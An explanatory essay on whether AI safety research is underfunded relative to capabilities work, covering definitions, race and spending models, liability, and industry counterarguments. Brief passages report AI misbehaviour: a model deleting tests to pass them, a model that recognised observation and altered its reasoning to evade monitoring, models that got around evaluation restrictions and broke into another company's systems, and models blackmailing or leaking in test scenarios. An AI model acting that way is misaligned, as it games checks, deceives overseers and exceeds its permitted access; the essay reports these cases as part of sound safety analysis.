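# The neglect of AI safety research, and technology as the remedy for technology's harms

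## What counts as safety research, and what the two complaints are

AI safety research is work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Capabilities research is work to make those systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Both happen inside the same companies, where they compete for staff, money and computers. Critics complain that safety research gets too small a share. A second complaint, made by some of these critics and by some people who don't share the first, is that when AI causes harm, the industry nearly always responds with more technology.

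A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples in 2026. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for a user. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, study and run its models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a frontier developer's compute between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. All three run on the same chips, so chip time used for one is unavailable to the others. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much goes to safety.

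Testing a new training recipe in the hope that the next model will solve harder programming problems is capabilities research. Safety research includes tricking a model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, then looking for a way to make those tricks fail. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, if a model is asked to get faulty software through its tests and deletes the tests, alignment researchers would look for a way to train a model that repairs the software instead. Safety research is broader than alignment because a system that does exactly what its user wants can still do a great deal of damage if the user wants it to.

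*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The agenda covers risk assessment, methods for building safer systems, tools for monitoring systems in use, and ways of preparing society for failures that still occur, but not research on AI policy.

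*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that showing a system is trustworthy takes a different kind of proof from showing it is powerful. Mainstream AI research succeeds by showing that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that nobody can make the system do something. A score of 99.9 percent is a fine result for a capabilities team, but it does not establish a safety claim, because the claim had to rule out the remaining 0.1 percent of cases.

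### Four cases on the boundary

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research in practice. A cloud provider can see whether a job on its machines is training a model or serving customers, Gan notes, but telling safety research from capabilities research is harder. Genuine safety work can also make a model more capable.

One disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the main model over many rounds until its answers score well with the second model. Researchers who cared about alignment did much of the early work. They argue that nobody can study the harder problems of alignment until a basic version is running. Critics reply that the method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell and so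 drew money into capabilities, which could be true even if the researchers are also right.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this sort of argument with a measurement. They condensed the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests followed their ranking on that score. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions with grading designed to match human preferences, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The general tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers treated anything under 40 percent as low. A model's "alignment" in this sense was therefore hard to tell apart from its general ability. A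 developer could train a bigger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research by goals that are measurably separable from general gains in capability.

Their figures come from models of 2024 and earlier, and from tests of what people like to read. A developer can use the same ratings technique to teach a model to refuse help with a weapon, which neither test measures. It seems best to sort this work by what the ratings reward, so that teaching a model to refuse the weapon request counts as safety research and teaching it to write tidier code counts as capabilities research. A definition by measured effect would be harder for a developer to abuse than one by purpose, but it could exclude a method that made systems both much safer and much more useful.

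Definitions of safety research differ on whether it includes protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned to do in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without oversight and tamper with its safeguards. Guarding them therefore prevents harm. But *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits *safety* to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which excludes theft. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which sorts papers into safety and ethics, also excludes protection from traditional cybersecurity threats. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also classifies research papers, includes work on "securing highly capable systems" against misuse, which would probably cover some research on protecting weights. Much of the work is ordinary corporate security, which a company with valuable trade secrets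 would pay for anyway. A sensible count would leave that out and include research into new ways of keeping a model from people who would misuse it.

Content moderation means stopping a service from producing or passing on harmful material, such as sexual images of children. Some of this work is clearly research. *Mind the Gap!* uses a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content as its example of a safety paper. The Singapore agenda of Bengio and colleagues covers filters for abuse images and trials of how chatbots affect mental health. On child safety, though, its contributors judge the science comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. Running an existing filter and answering users' reports may be valuable, but they are operating costs and do not belong in a research total. Safety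 research also borders on AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Whose Safety?* assigns work on social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier safety, so a study of whether a filter treats some groups unfairly would usually fall outside the safety total.

Leaving out tests of dangerous abilities would change the picture of safety research most. In these tests, researchers check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice towards a biological weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against hurrying towards AI that matches people at most mental work, describes much of AI safety research as risk evaluation, including tests of this kind. Yet the tester needs the skills of a capabilities researcher, because a test is worth little unless it draws out the best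 the model can do. A test can also show that an ability is present far more easily than that it is absent, and a safety claim requires showing absence. Even then, a test makes nothing safer until somebody acts on the result. The case for counting such tests as safety research is that developers and regulators consult the results when deciding whether a model may be released, and under what restrictions.

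Every count of safety research depends on where the counter draws these lines. *Whose Safety?* calls its definitions "our main design decision". The columnist Parmy Olson ran into the same problem in March 2026, when she wanted a head count of safety staff for a column that Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The developers would not supply one, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search public profiles. It looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure or protect users from psychosis, and it also included people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". Anthropic still said the count of its staff was much too low, because safety was "not siloed into one function". The objection suits Anthropic, but it may also be correct, because if the engineer who trains a model also trains it to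 refuse dangerous requests, that work will not show up in a job title. Anthropic declined to give its own figure, so outsiders cannot check.

### The complaint about quantity and the complaint about remedies

The complaint about quantity is that the world does too little safety research relative to capabilities research. Jan Brauner, a computer scientist, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the AI world was pushing capabilities further and further, "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". People who make this complaint usually blame competition, since a developer that stops to make its product safer may fall behind one that does not.

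The complaint about remedies is that developers respond to harm almost entirely with technical measures. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, and its developer trains a second model to spot such conversations. The developer could also have kept the product away from vulnerable people, accepted legal liability for the harm, or released it a year later after trials. Critics call the second model a technological fix, meaning a technical device or process used in place of a change in behaviour, institutions or law.

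A person can hold either complaint without the other. A researcher who regards alignment as an unsolved technical problem may want ten times the present spending on it and have no objection to a technical remedy. A lawyer who blames the trouble on weak liability rules may not care how large the safety budget is, or may suspect a large one of being a way to delay regulation. Spending more on safety research to address the first complaint can also make the second worse, because the money will mostly buy more technology.

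The two complaints are also compatible. The Singapore agenda of Bengio and colleagues states that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and it calls for more research. It also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they do not. These last two claims are close to the complaint about remedies, even though the agenda itself covers only technical research.

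*Mind the Gap!* defines AI safety by its technical challenges and classifies AI governance as ethics. Such a definition makes safety research technical from the start, so finding that it is technical reveals nothing about the industry. A fair test of the complaint about remedies has to look at what developers and governments do when AI causes harm, including anything they do outside research.

### From head counts to a demand for one-third

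Early versions of the complaint about quantity relied on head counts. An informal tally from 2022, now out of date, estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, some 300 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. Such tallies start from organisations known for safety work. They miss university researchers who study the same problems under another name, and they can include employees who do other work. The true number was probably higher, but it would have had to be many times higher for the field not to seem very small.

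Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called for more safety research in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, posted as a preprint in October 2023 and published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety. They argued that the gap between safety and capabilities research would not close by itself, because developers can advance capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power but cannot solve the open problems of safety that way.

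The published version calls on the big technology companies and public research funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to ensuring safety and ethical use. It does not derive the fraction, but justifies it by the stakes and describes it as comparable to what the same bodies spend on capabilities. That description fits only if a good part of the budget goes to neither purpose, because if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would receive only half as much.

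The demand concerns spending, so the share of a developer's publications or staff devoted to safety cannot show directly whether the developer meets it. The demand also defines safety research broadly, including work on honesty, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), tests of dangerous abilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and methods for reducing bias, which a narrow definition would leave to AI ethics. The paper classes information security separately, as a governance measure, along with legal liability and the power to halt development. It calls for those measures as well as the research money, partly because it was unclear, as the paper admits, whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

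## The argument that competition leaves safety research underfunded

A call for one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety makes sense only if developers would otherwise spend too little on it. Economists can explain how that might happen even if everyone in charge is sensible and well-meaning. A company weighs the costs and benefits to itself, but much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to others.

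### Why a careful company would still spend too little

Suppose an AI system helps someone build and release a virus. Most of the people who fall ill will not be the developer's shareholders or customers. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the decision-makers. The developer would also suffer, through lawsuits and lost sales, but it sets its safety budget according to its own losses, which may be a small fraction of the total harm.

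Safety findings are also easy to copy. If one developer works out how to stop models from lying to their users and publishes the method, its rivals get the benefit without paying for the research. It could keep the method secret, but then its rivals' models would go on lying. Findings about capabilities leak too, but a company can charge for a more capable model until its rivals catch up, whereas customers may never notice that a model has become less likely to help someone make a virus.

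A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and the worst disasters might leave no court to award damages at all. If a court awards $100 billion against a company that owns $5 billion, the victims will collect $5 billion, and the shareholders usually won't owe the rest. A $100 billion disaster therefore costs the owners no more than a $5 billion one, so they have no financial reason to pay for work that would reduce the damage from $100 billion to $5 billion.

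Companies also have an incentive to arrive first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the rewards as market share, the best talent and data, and the chance to set industry standards. A company that spends an extra six months on testing risks losing all of these. If every company tests less to get ahead, they finish in much the same order, but with less safe products. Each then invests less in safety than it would prefer. Such a company might welcome a rule that bound all its competitors too, whereas a company that merely ignores harm to outsiders would not.

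### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company is about to release a system that has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster if nobody does any safety work on it. Call that chance p, and let x be what the company spends on safety. Spending lowers the chance of disaster to p·exp(−x/k), where k measures how hard the problem is. With k at $1 billion, each extra billion removes about 63 percent of whatever risk remains. If the company would lose L in a disaster, its expected total cost is

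x + p·exp(−x/k)·L

and it picks the x that makes this as small as possible. The next dollar of safety spending saves (pL/k)·exp(−x/k) dollars of expected loss. The company should keep going until that saving drops to one dollar, which happens at

x = k·ln(pL/k)

and leaves a chance of disaster of k/L.

Suppose the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion. The company spends $0.92 billion on safety and leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A planner who counts the full $100 billion would spend $3.91 billion and leave a 1 percent chance. The extra $2.99 billion would prevent $19 billion of expected damage but save the company only $0.95 billion, so the company has too little to gain from spending it. Making the company liable for all $100 billion would not change its spending if it has only $5 billion to lose.

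The planner's loss is twenty times as large as the company's, but the planner spends only about four times as much, because in this example each billion reduces the risk by less than the one before. The gap is wider when the problem is harder, which means a larger k. If k is $3 billion, the first dollar of safety work saves the company only 83 cents, so the company spends nothing and the risk stays at 50 percent. The planner spends $8.44 billion and reduces the risk to 3 percent.

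Suppose k is again $1 billion, four such companies each face a separate disaster, and every safety finding spreads freely among them. Each company stops spending once the group's total reaches $0.92 billion, because beyond that point another dollar saves it less than a dollar. If the four could reach an agreement, they would spend a total of $2.30 billion and cut the risk at each company from 20 percent to 5 percent. That budget is best for the companies as a group, without counting the harm to outsiders.

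Suppose that safety work also causes delay, which makes a company less likely to be first. If each dollar of safety work costs a single company another dollar in expected lost business, its safety spending falls to $0.22 billion and the risk rises to 40 percent. If the expected loss is $1.50 per dollar, the company spends nothing on safety.

A developer's loss from delay is a fixed number here, but in practice it depends on how fast its rivals are moving, which depends on how fast they expect everyone else to move. Economists and other researchers study this with race models, in which developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first.

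### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a simple race model that later papers often cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

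Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can represent how much of the reward it loses by coming second.

The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is 1, the widest possible gap in capability equals the gain from dropping every precaution. A larger μ means cutting corners helps less.

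Two teams have both chosen safety s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so its expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(2e). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

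With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had kept to full safety, each would still have had an even chance of finishing first, with no risk of disaster. The race therefore halves each team's expected payoff. The teams cut their precautions even though they suffer the disaster themselves, so the result does not depend on harm to anyone outside the race.

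The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* cover any number of teams and three states of knowledge. With μ at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a higher μ. As μ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

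Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts its safety whenever its lead is smaller than the enmity, e. Ignorance is always safest, but whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the parameters. At high enmity, public knowledge tends to be worse. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 33 percent when each team knows only its own. At low enmity and low μ the order can reverse, as it does in the table.

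Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model leaves out a good deal. Each team chooses only once and can't observe the others and respond. The model treats safety only as something a team gives up for speed, so it doesn't include spending on research that could make a given speed safer.

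### Dividing money and compute

Later models include developers' budgets. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that buy compute and split it between safety and performance. In the model, when the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety. A higher price holds back both, so the effect on safety depends on which it holds back more.

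Subsidies also have mixed effects in this model. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, presumably because a developer with a big enough lead can be careful without being overtaken. Subsidising a developer usually improves safety if it believes safety to be much harder than its rivals think, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. This result counts against the reasoning of any company that joins the race on the grounds that it is a bit more careful than the rest.

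*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market passes a critical size, after which they expect to lose from achieving it but race anyway.

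Dziuda explains this last result in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. On this account, an executive could sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation, and still spend billions on building it. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, they may leave firms enough to pay for safety as well.

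In these models, a firm hurries both because it bears only part of the harm it risks and because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two motives. In his illustration, three developers each put half their compute into capabilities research. They pass through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three jointly, the period would last 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not offer it as a forecast.

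Without the reward for arriving early, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. If the reward remains but each developer counts all the harm its own research might do to the three of them, the risk falls to 33 percent. The two motives multiply each other, so each one's share of the gap depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the reward accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, its share drops to 44 percent, so we can't tell from the model which motive matters more.

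Gan's main results hold safety research at 5 percent of compute, so they are more about speed than safety budgets. When he raises that share to 25 percent for all developers, the racing developers also raise capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving less for customers. The risk still falls, but only to about 54 percent, and more safety research does not remove the pressure to hurry in this model.

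### What society might want to spend

The race models show why developers might spend too little, but they don't estimate how much society as a whole should spend. The economist Charles Jones estimated this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide on safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. If the money could remove the whole risk, that would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year for a decade or two.

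Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits that the analogy is loose and that nobody showed 4 percent was the right amount.

His model allows for the possibility that spending does not work very well. People divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. The risk is 1 percent if they spend nothing. It falls exponentially with spending, as in the invented example above, but never below 0.5 percent, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75 percent. The model gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

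On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in every year of the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk reduces the best budget to 8.3 percent of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget is 5.9 percent. If the danger is 20 years away, it is 10.2 percent a year, because there is more time to spread the cost. Counting the welfare of one future generation the size of today's population raises the best budget to 29.5 percent.

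Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, such as an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States, in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent.

Spending nothing is best when the danger is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. In his standard case, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would fall to 0.3, and the best budget would be zero.

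Very little is known about how effective the spending would be, and Jones considers nearly the whole range from useless to almost perfect. His budget is also for anything that reduces the risk, which could include vaccine stockpiles as well as research. It's doubtful that safety research alone could make good use of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The estimate is better evidence that total spending should be large than that any particular share should go to research.

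The calculation assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. In an earlier paper, Jones asked whether to develop it at all, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Somebody who accepts both papers could therefore support a huge safety budget and still want AI development to go ahead. On how the best budget differs from what companies would choose, Jones says only that the actions of AI labs have "clearly huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

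### When safety does not slow a developer down

The race models are built on the assumption that safety slows development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers bear a cost that careless ones avoid, and they also move more slowly. *Information Hazards in AI Races* refers to an "inherent safety-performance tradeoff". But some safety work also improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to have done.

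If each dollar of safety work in the invented example brought in 80 cents of extra sales, the company bearing $5 billion of the loss would spend $2.53 billion and leave a risk of 4 percent. At 95 cents, it would spend $3.91 billion, the same amount the original planner chose. The argument for underfunding therefore depends heavily on how much of its cost safety research recovers through extra sales.

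*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a race can produce either too much or too little safety research, depending on how well safety research pays compared with other research. Safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should produce a good deal of it for many types of accident. But the paper finds signs of neglect where the danger is catastrophic, and the argument that competition leaves safety research underfunded seems most plausible when limited to such dangers. A customer who gets faulty code from a model can complain or switch to a rival, so developers have reason to fix the fault. But customers can't tell whether the model would help a stranger start a pandemic, and may not pay extra for one that wouldn't.

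Some evidence shows how people behave when safety does slow them down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the choices. But the experimenters built the trade-off into the game, so the result shows how people respond to it, not whether AI developers face it. The participants also had no boards, lawyers or engineers to answer to.

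The reward for being first may be smaller than in the models. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. (A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it.) If that is right, a developer gives up less by waiting. In Gan's model, developers who immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, however, copying takes time, and even a short lead may be worth a lot to a company that needs to raise money.

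Fear of the disaster itself might also slow a race, though economists' models disagree about this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that shared danger does not deter anyone, because the catastrophe would hurt every competitor and so cancels out when each decides how early to release. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that it sometimes does. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and both face disaster if capabilities run ahead of safety. The firms always race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high enough, and may do either in between.

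The disagreement seems to be about whether holding back can lower the danger. One firm's caution achieves little if a rival will go ahead regardless, but both can stay safe if the rival can see that caution and respond to it. In the unpublished *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that companies would settle on very low safety, because they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research.

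In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how what firms know about each other affects whether they stop racing. They begin with a January 2026 remark by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In their model, two firms decide when to stop developing, and neither can restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If firms take long enough to find out, both may continue until there is a disaster, because a firm that stops alone loses business without ending the danger. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop.

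In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information made matters worse. The two results concern different information. Learning that a rival is almost as capable gives a team a reason to cut corners, while seeing that a rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. But a firm that expects to learn quickly of a rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so secrecy is less attractive than the earlier model suggests.

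### When liability, insurance or reputation would close the gap

Liability raises the loss a company expects to bear. In the invented example, a company that had to pay the full $100 billion would spend exactly what the planner would. For that to happen in practice, victims must trace the harm to the company and prove it, the damages must cover everything lost, and the company must be able to pay. These conditions might hold when a chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice, but probably none of them would hold if somebody designed a virus with help from several models.

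Compulsory insurance could deal with the limit on assets. Suppose the law required the company to carry $100 billion of cover, and the insurer set the premium at the expected damage. The company would again choose to spend $3.91 billion on safety, because every cut in risk would lower its premium. With a premium of $1 billion, its total cost would be $4.91 billion. Without insurance, its safety spending and its own expected loss come to only $1.92 billion, so it would not buy that much cover voluntarily. The insurer must also be able to measure the risk and pay $100 billion. If it charges careful and careless companies the same, the premium gives neither a reason to spend more.

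A company that neglects safety also risks its reputation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public finds out which developers have ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. In the invented example, a company that would lose $45 billion of future profits on top of the $5 billion would spend $3.22 billion and leave a 2 percent risk, which is most of the way to the planner's result. A large developer with substantial future profits to lose may therefore be more careful than the argument about limited liability suggests. But reputation only protects safety if customers have a safer alternative and hear about the neglect, and they won't hear about a near miss that the company keeps quiet.

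Liability, insurance and reputation all make a developer take more account of the harm it might cause, but they don't remove the reward for being first. In Gan's 75 percent scenario, the risk of catastrophe was still 33 percent when each developer counted all the harm its own research might do to the group, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. His model leaves out losses to the public, so making developers liable for those too might lower the 33 percent. But no court or insurer could make a developer pay after human extinction, so any charge for that risk would have to come beforehand.

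## The argument that the shortfall is overstated

According to economic theory, developers have a motive to do too little safety research, but a motive doesn't show how much they do. Some people in the industry think developers already do far more than outsiders notice. Others argue that customers pay for safety, that safety research depends on capabilities research, or that the field could not make good use of much more money. Some reject the premise because they think the danger is exaggerated or worry about different harms.

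### Safety work outside the safety teams

When Anthropic objected to a low count of its safety staff, it said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This makes engineering sense because a model's behaviour depends on the data its developers choose, the answers they reward in training and the tools they let it use. A separate team that first sees the model a month before release can report faults, but by then it may be too late to fix their causes.

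OpenAI reorganised along these lines in 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under an executive who runs both research and safety, and told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. Each side may be right about a different task. The engineer who designs the training can prevent more faults than an inspector can, but is a poor choice to decide whether to hold back months of their own work.

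Spreading safety work across teams also makes it hard to tell whether a company is doing more or less of it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to a correction in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the amount of work changed.

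In 2024 Microsoft reported that 400 people worked on responsible AI, a wider category than safety research, and that "more than half" did so full time. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) pointed out that almost half might therefore have only occasional duties. If 201 people worked on it full time, the total would be equivalent to about 220 full-time staff if the other 199 gave it a tenth of their time, and about 380 if they gave it nine-tenths.

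Some developers say that safety work is spread through every team. This is plausible, but they could settle much of the argument by reporting how much staff time and compute they devote to safety and to other work.

### Customers who pay for reliable models

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, believes the market will reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she says in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. A bank that uses a model to answer customers would be harmed if the model invented a fee or revealed somebody's balance. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than its competitors'. Fortune's earlier article *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credited the same emphasis with helping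 the company win over big businesses.

If safety increases sales, as in the invented example where extra sales recovered most of its cost, competition could increase safety research rather than reduce it.

However, customers can only reward what they can see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In an internal test of how models use a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4 percent with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly. A business customer would soon notice if a model stopped ignoring instructions, but might never read the reasoning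 that safety researchers rely on to find out what a model is doing.

A reputation for safety may also help developers sell their products. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had all advertised jobs for people to communicate their work on responsible AI. Such publicity can be useful, and one OpenAI advertisement asked for somebody to explain the remaining uncertainties as well as the precautions. But if buyers can't check the research behind the message, a developer can gain more by improving the message than by improving the research. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, while working at OpenAI, grew concerned that rapid scaling and market incentives together could undermine safety.

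### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Some faults hardly show up in weak models, so researchers need strong ones to study them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody or leak information. Models that did better on tests of knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Anyone who had studied only the weaker models would have underestimated the problem. On this view, a developer that stopped building frontier models would lose its best subjects for safety research.

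But researchers can study a model without owning it. Wang and colleagues were independent researchers who reached the models through online interfaces. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 tests using about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or about six weeks on one chip. Research on a model's internal workings needs its weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. A Mozilla report of September 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

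Four months can still matter, because outsiders can't study how a model behaves without access to it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders without access to those models could not have studied that behaviour in them. This is a reason to give safety researchers early access to frontier models, and perhaps to want some careful developers at the frontier. It doesn't follow that developers must advance as fast as they do, or that a small share for safety is enough.

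### Whether richer developers can afford more safety

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, has a more precise argument for why capabilities research might help. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a developer as giving up some of an AI system's usefulness in return for safety. One precaution might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20 percent would. Researchers can help by inventing precautions that give the same protection with less loss of usefulness. They can also try to increase the safety budget, the amount of usefulness that the developer will give up.

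Suppose the developer shares the safety researchers' concerns but has to hurry because of a rival. If each gain in capability is worth less to the developer than the last, it will give up more usefulness for safety as it becomes more capable. For example, a developer that is six months ahead and wants to finish at least four months ahead can spend two months on precautions. If a discovery extends its lead to nine months, it can spend five.

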